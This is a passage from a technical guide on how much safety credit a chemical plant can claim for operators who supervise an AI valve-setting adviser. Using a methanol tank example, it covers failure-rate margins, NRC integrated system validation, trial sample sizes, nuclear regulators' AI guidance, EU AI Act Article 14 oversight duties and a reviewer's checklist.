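| Longer explanation that prevents every misjudgement | 9.0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Longer explanation, and warning a minute earlier | 3.7% | 2% | 5.6% |

The longer explanation misses the 10% target. Its designers presumably hoped it would reduce misjudgements, but even if it prevented all of them, the total would still be worse than with the original design. Only the earlier warning makes up for the extra minute.

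The 2% rate of judgement errors is an assumption, and the safety case should label it as one. It may be too low for operators in a hurry. The original design can tolerate a rate of up to 6.5% before it misses the target, but the design with the longer explanation can tolerate only 1.1%. Equipment failures reduce these margins. If a gauge, alarm or valve fails in 3% of emergencies, the total failure rate for the original design rises from 5.6% to 8.5%.

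The plant cannot work out the judgement error from the adviser's failure rate. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. A supplier's accuracy figure describes past cases, which may differ from the next emergency.

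The plant can instead calculate how often the adviser could be wrong before the safety case failed. Leaving equipment failures aside, if operators catch 80% of wrong recommendations and make no other mistakes, the adviser could be wrong in about a third of emergencies before the total reached 10%. If operators catch only 40%, it could be wrong in no more than 11%. The case therefore depends heavily on the catch rate, which the plant can at least estimate by planting errors.

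In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), of the Halden research project in Norway, argues that most modern methods of human reliability analysis still work when AI is involved, because they start from the person's role rather than the technology. Bye also argues that the safety requirements should stay the same. AI engineers may describe a system as right 94% of the time, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. An operator with an AI adviser cannot come close to that, so where the potential harm is severe, other protection has to provide most of the reliability.

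### How much credit the operator can earn

A failure rate of 5.6% would reduce the risk by a factor of about 18. But under the British guidance on operator response described earlier, the plant can claim a factor of at most ten unless the alarm and the response meet the stricter requirements for a safety instrumented system. Another reason for restraint is that few plants could prove even a factor of ten by testing, because of the sampling problem described below.

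The plant should also claim the credit only once. The operator's response to the alarm and the operator's use of the adviser are not independent layers of protection, because both depend on the same person and perhaps the same pressure gauge. If the case claims a factor of ten for each, it should not multiply them to claim a factor of 100. Stopping the pump at the deadline is not an independent layer either, because an operator who wrongly believes that the valve has solved the problem has no reason to stop the pump. An automatic trip with its own gauge can count separately.

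### Integrated system validation

Separate tests of timing, awareness and understanding don't show that everything works together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out a procedure for testing this, called integrated system validation, in NUREG-0711, its guide to reviewing how well a plant's design suits the people who run it, last revised in 2012. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets reviewers of new reactor designs concentrate on the human actions that matter most to safety, since some of those designs may rely on no operator action.

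The test comes after the designers have corrected the significant problems they already know about. It has these main parts:

1. **An independent team.** Its members may work for the same company but must never have helped with the design.
2. **A realistic simulator.** It reproduces the whole control room, including screens that the scenarios don't need, background noise and delays in the data.
3. **Scenarios.** They cover normal operation, disturbances and accidents. Each crew gets a similar range, and the order varies so that the easy scenario does not always come first.
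4. **Representative crews.** They are real operators, not trainers or engineers, and include crews at minimum staffing. The plant may not pick its best performers or people who took part in earlier evaluations.
5. **Training.** Participants practise until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios.
6. **Measures.** They cover the plant's behaviour, the operators' tasks, situational awareness, workload and physical matters such as whether people can reach the controls.
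7. **Acceptance criteria.** The plant sets these before the test and says which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result.

The NRC wants detailed scenarios and criteria beforehand and rejects submissions that only promise to develop them. Otherwise, plant staff could see that operators took 640 seconds and then find a reason to accept 650.

A criterion can come from an engineering requirement, a comparison with an existing system, a norm based on many earlier systems, or expert judgement. For the tank, the plant might set these:

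| Measure | Purpose | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure | Pass or fail | Stays above atmospheric |
| Time from the alarm until the pressure is steady | Pass or fail | Under 600 seconds |
| Answer about the nitrogen supply | Pass or fail | Correct |
| Response to a planted error | Pass or fail | Operator rejects the advice before acting on it |
| Workload rating | Explanation | No higher than in the existing control room |
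| Order in which the operator checks readings | Explanation | Supply pressure before valve |

NUREG-0711 has no specific measure of whether an operator understands an AI system's explanation, so the plant has to add deliberate errors to the test scenarios itself. The scenarios should include a failed controller, a failed source, a source that weakens gradually, a frozen pump-speed reading and a blank adviser panel, and at least some runs should include other alarms.

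The NRC also asks for a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real operation than in the test. A run that ends at 595 seconds meets the criterion but is weak evidence that the next one will. A different person or team must check the analysis, and the plant must correct any failure on a pass-or-fail measure before the NRC accepts the design.

Finally, the plant has to record how the test differs from real operation. The NRC's examples include the lack of any conflict between production and safety. This matters for the tank because stopping a simulated pump loses no production. At Milford Haven, staff kept a unit running when they should have shut it down, and a simulator run might not have revealed their reluctance to stop it.

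### How many trials are enough

NUREG-0711 sets no minimum number of crews for the validation, but a plant that claims a success rate needs enough trials to support it. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of n passes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 trials and 4.7% for 29. A plant therefore needs 29 passes in 29 independent trials to claim at least 90% success with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, it needs 46 trials in total, and if two fail, it needs 61.

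A good design can easily fail this test. With the tank's 5.6% chance of failure, the probability of 29 straight passes is 19%. The plant would need about 250 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that the design meets the target.

Few plants have 29 crews, and repeated runs by the same crew are not independent, because a crew that handles one nitrogen failure well will probably handle the next one well. Suppose six crews do five runs each and pass all 30. If the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.3, the 30 runs are equivalent to about 14 independent ones and support a success rate of about 80%. If each crew did one run and passed, the six runs would support a rate of 61%.

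ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the same standard, 90% detection at 95% confidence, as the target for an AI system that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Images of defective welds are scarce because manufacturers make few such welds, but once developers have the images, they can test the software on all of them in an afternoon. Operators are harder to test repeatedly because each test takes hours and they remember the last one.

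Recording how long operators take, instead of whether they pass, may reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the operators' average time is 360 seconds, the standard deviation is 120 seconds and the limit is fixed at 600 seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, 18 operators are enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% would finish in time. If they instead follow the lognormal distribution that the NRC recommends, with a median of 360 seconds and a 95th percentile 1.6 times as long, the number rises to nearly 30, and recording times no longer saves any trials. Times also don't show whether the operators did the right thing.

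A plant with 12 operators who each pass once can claim a success rate of about 78%, which reduces the risk by a factor of four to five. To support a higher claim, it could pool results with plants that have the same tank, screens and training. Otherwise, it could accept the lower claim and rely more on the automatic trip. It should not enlarge the sample by counting the same operators more than once.

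### What nuclear regulators have said

Regulators have published more about AI in nuclear plants than about AI advisers in chemical plants. Most of the nuclear material is advice or research, not binding rules, but the same problems arise in chemical plants.

**Time to check.** The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems into four regions by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. In region three, failure could be serious, but people can verify the output before acting on it. In region four, they may not be able to verify it in a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the harm if it doesn't.

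The reviewer should classify each use of the tank's adviser by the time the operator has left, rather than classify the product once. The adviser nominally belongs in region three because the operator makes the decision, and that is fair when ten minutes are left. When only 45 seconds are left, the operator cannot check a valve setting, so the adviser is in effect in region four.

The joint paper also considers an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. No standard specifically covers such a system, so the regulators would expect the plant to apply existing standards for control rooms and software and identify what those standards leave out. The plant would then use conventional equipment or other measures to address the remaining risk. The regulators warn that operators may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, and so no longer be an effective backup.

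Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned two reports from the consultancy Adelard, both completed in March 2026. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) divides the way people detect errors into steps. Someone first suspects an error, then confirms it, looks for its cause, stops it from doing more harm, and corrects the system so that it does not recur. Anyone who cannot deal with the problem alone has to report it to someone who can.

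The operator at the tank has ten minutes to suspect the error, confirm it and prevent the harm, but finding the fault in the software can wait until the next day. For each plausible error, the plant's staff should be able to name the reading that would first make an operator suspicious. Sometimes no such reading exists, because a wrong output can look entirely reasonable.

If an AI system's failure would significantly affect a safety function, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the risk as medium when people or simple monitors can detect the failure and high when they cannot. Advisory systems generally rate as low risk for autonomy, but Adelard warns that one could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision. When a failure is hard to distinguish from normal output, the plant cannot rely on an operator to step in.

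In the first report, Adelard sets out three claims that could justify using AI: that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, that something else prevents those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes larger risks than it introduces. The safety case for the tank cannot rely on the first claim, because a bad valve setting may let air in. The second is the most promising, provided that whatever prevents the harm is identified and tested. The third would need evidence that operators do better overall with the adviser than with an earlier alarm alone, which the trials so far do not provide.

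**Explanations as evidence.** In the Nuclear Energy Agency's International RegLab Project, regulators, companies and AI developers considered a hypothetical AI system that detects anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they drew up a mock safety case for it. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety implications are high, and that defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, remains fundamental. They also wanted good evidence that the data are representative and well managed.

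That judgement comes from discussions, not an experiment, but the case of the frozen pump-speed gauge supports it, because a faithful explanation of a wrong setting does not protect the tank.

Adelard goes further and says that current AI cannot give a meaningful explanation of its outputs. This claim is reasonable for the black-box agent that calculates the valve setting in the CISC adviser, but too sweeping for the diagram that chooses the procedure, because engineers can inspect the diagram's probabilities and utilities. Adelard accepts that some models, such as decision trees, are easier to explain.

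**Changes after approval.** Retraining a model can alter its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change, so Adelard expects more extensive retesting than for ordinary software. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. Its report, which is not a formal regulatory position, also says safety cases should consider the long-term loss of staff skills, particularly where people make the final decision or have to step in when the AI is unavailable; both conditions apply to the tank.

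### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, human oversight is becoming a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
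- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

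A system can count as high-risk in two main ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and August 2027 for the Annex I products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

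An adviser that helps keep an electricity grid within safe limits could well fall under Annex III. The methanol tank's adviser is a less clear case. Chemical production is not on the Annex III list, so this adviser would be covered only if it were a safety component of a product under Annex I. The Act counts a component as a safety component if, among other things, its failure endangers people or property. A company that takes credit for an adviser in its safety case will therefore find it hard to argue that the adviser has nothing to do with safety, though taking that credit does not by itself bring the adviser under either annex.

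Article 14 sets no pass mark, time limit or number of trials. A provider could supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without establishing whether the plant's operators catch a bad valve setting within ten minutes. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". For the tank, there cannot, unless the operator only has to carry out a rehearsed action that is safe whatever the cause.

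Article 14 does not use the three levels of oversight that Adelard attributes to the law, in which a person commands the AI, approves its main decisions or supervises it. Giving an operator the final decision does not by itself satisfy the article.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can put these questions to the plant:

1. Which faults, liquid levels, crew sizes and software versions does the claim cover?
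2. Does the time required run until the pressure is steady, and is there enough time in the fullest tank covered?
3. Did the timings come from operators who did not know which fault was coming, with other alarms sounding?
4. Did the plant set its pass marks for awareness and planted errors before the tests?
5. Did operators reject wrong advice during live runs, and did they also accept correct advice?
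6. What happens to the recommendation when engineers change an input that the explanation mentions, or one that it leaves out?
7. Which instrument would expose bad advice, and does the adviser use the same one?
8. Does the total include time failures, judgement errors and equipment failures, with every assumed figure labelled?
9. How many independent trials support the success rate, and how many failed?
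10. Has the plant counted the same operator or gauge in more than one layer of protection?
11. Who decides whether a software update, new display or change of staff requires a new test?

When an answer is missing, the reviewer can still approve part of the claim, unless the gap leaves nothing to approve. For example, if the plant has tested only half-full tanks, the reviewer can approve the claim for half-full tanks.

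### When the operator should get no credit

Giving no credit means that the calculation treats the operator as certain to fail. The operator should still try to save the tank, but the plant has to be safe enough without that help. This applies when:

- **The response doesn't fit.** The estimated time required is longer than the time available, even if the quickest operators could finish.
- **The operator cannot tell the faults apart.** Two conditions need different actions but look the same on every source the operator can consult in time.
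- **Nothing independent can expose bad advice.** The operator's only check uses the same reading that misled the adviser, and no single action is safe in every likely case.
- **The emergency disables the response.** For example, the power failure that stops the nitrogen also blanks the screens.
- **Nobody may be there.** The smallest permitted crew can leave the control room empty, or the same person has to handle another emergency at the same time.
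- **The evidence is for a different system.** The plant has changed the adviser or the display in a way that could affect the response, and has not repeated the relevant tests.

The fuller tank meets the first condition for setting the valve. Stopping the pump is quicker, but only five minutes are available, and the time budget allows three of them for noticing and diagnosing the fault. Unless the plant can show that operators reliably stop the pump in time, the automatic trip has to protect the fuller tank on its own. The trip should act early enough for the pump to stop before air can enter, and should take its pressure reading from a gauge that neither the alarm nor the adviser uses.
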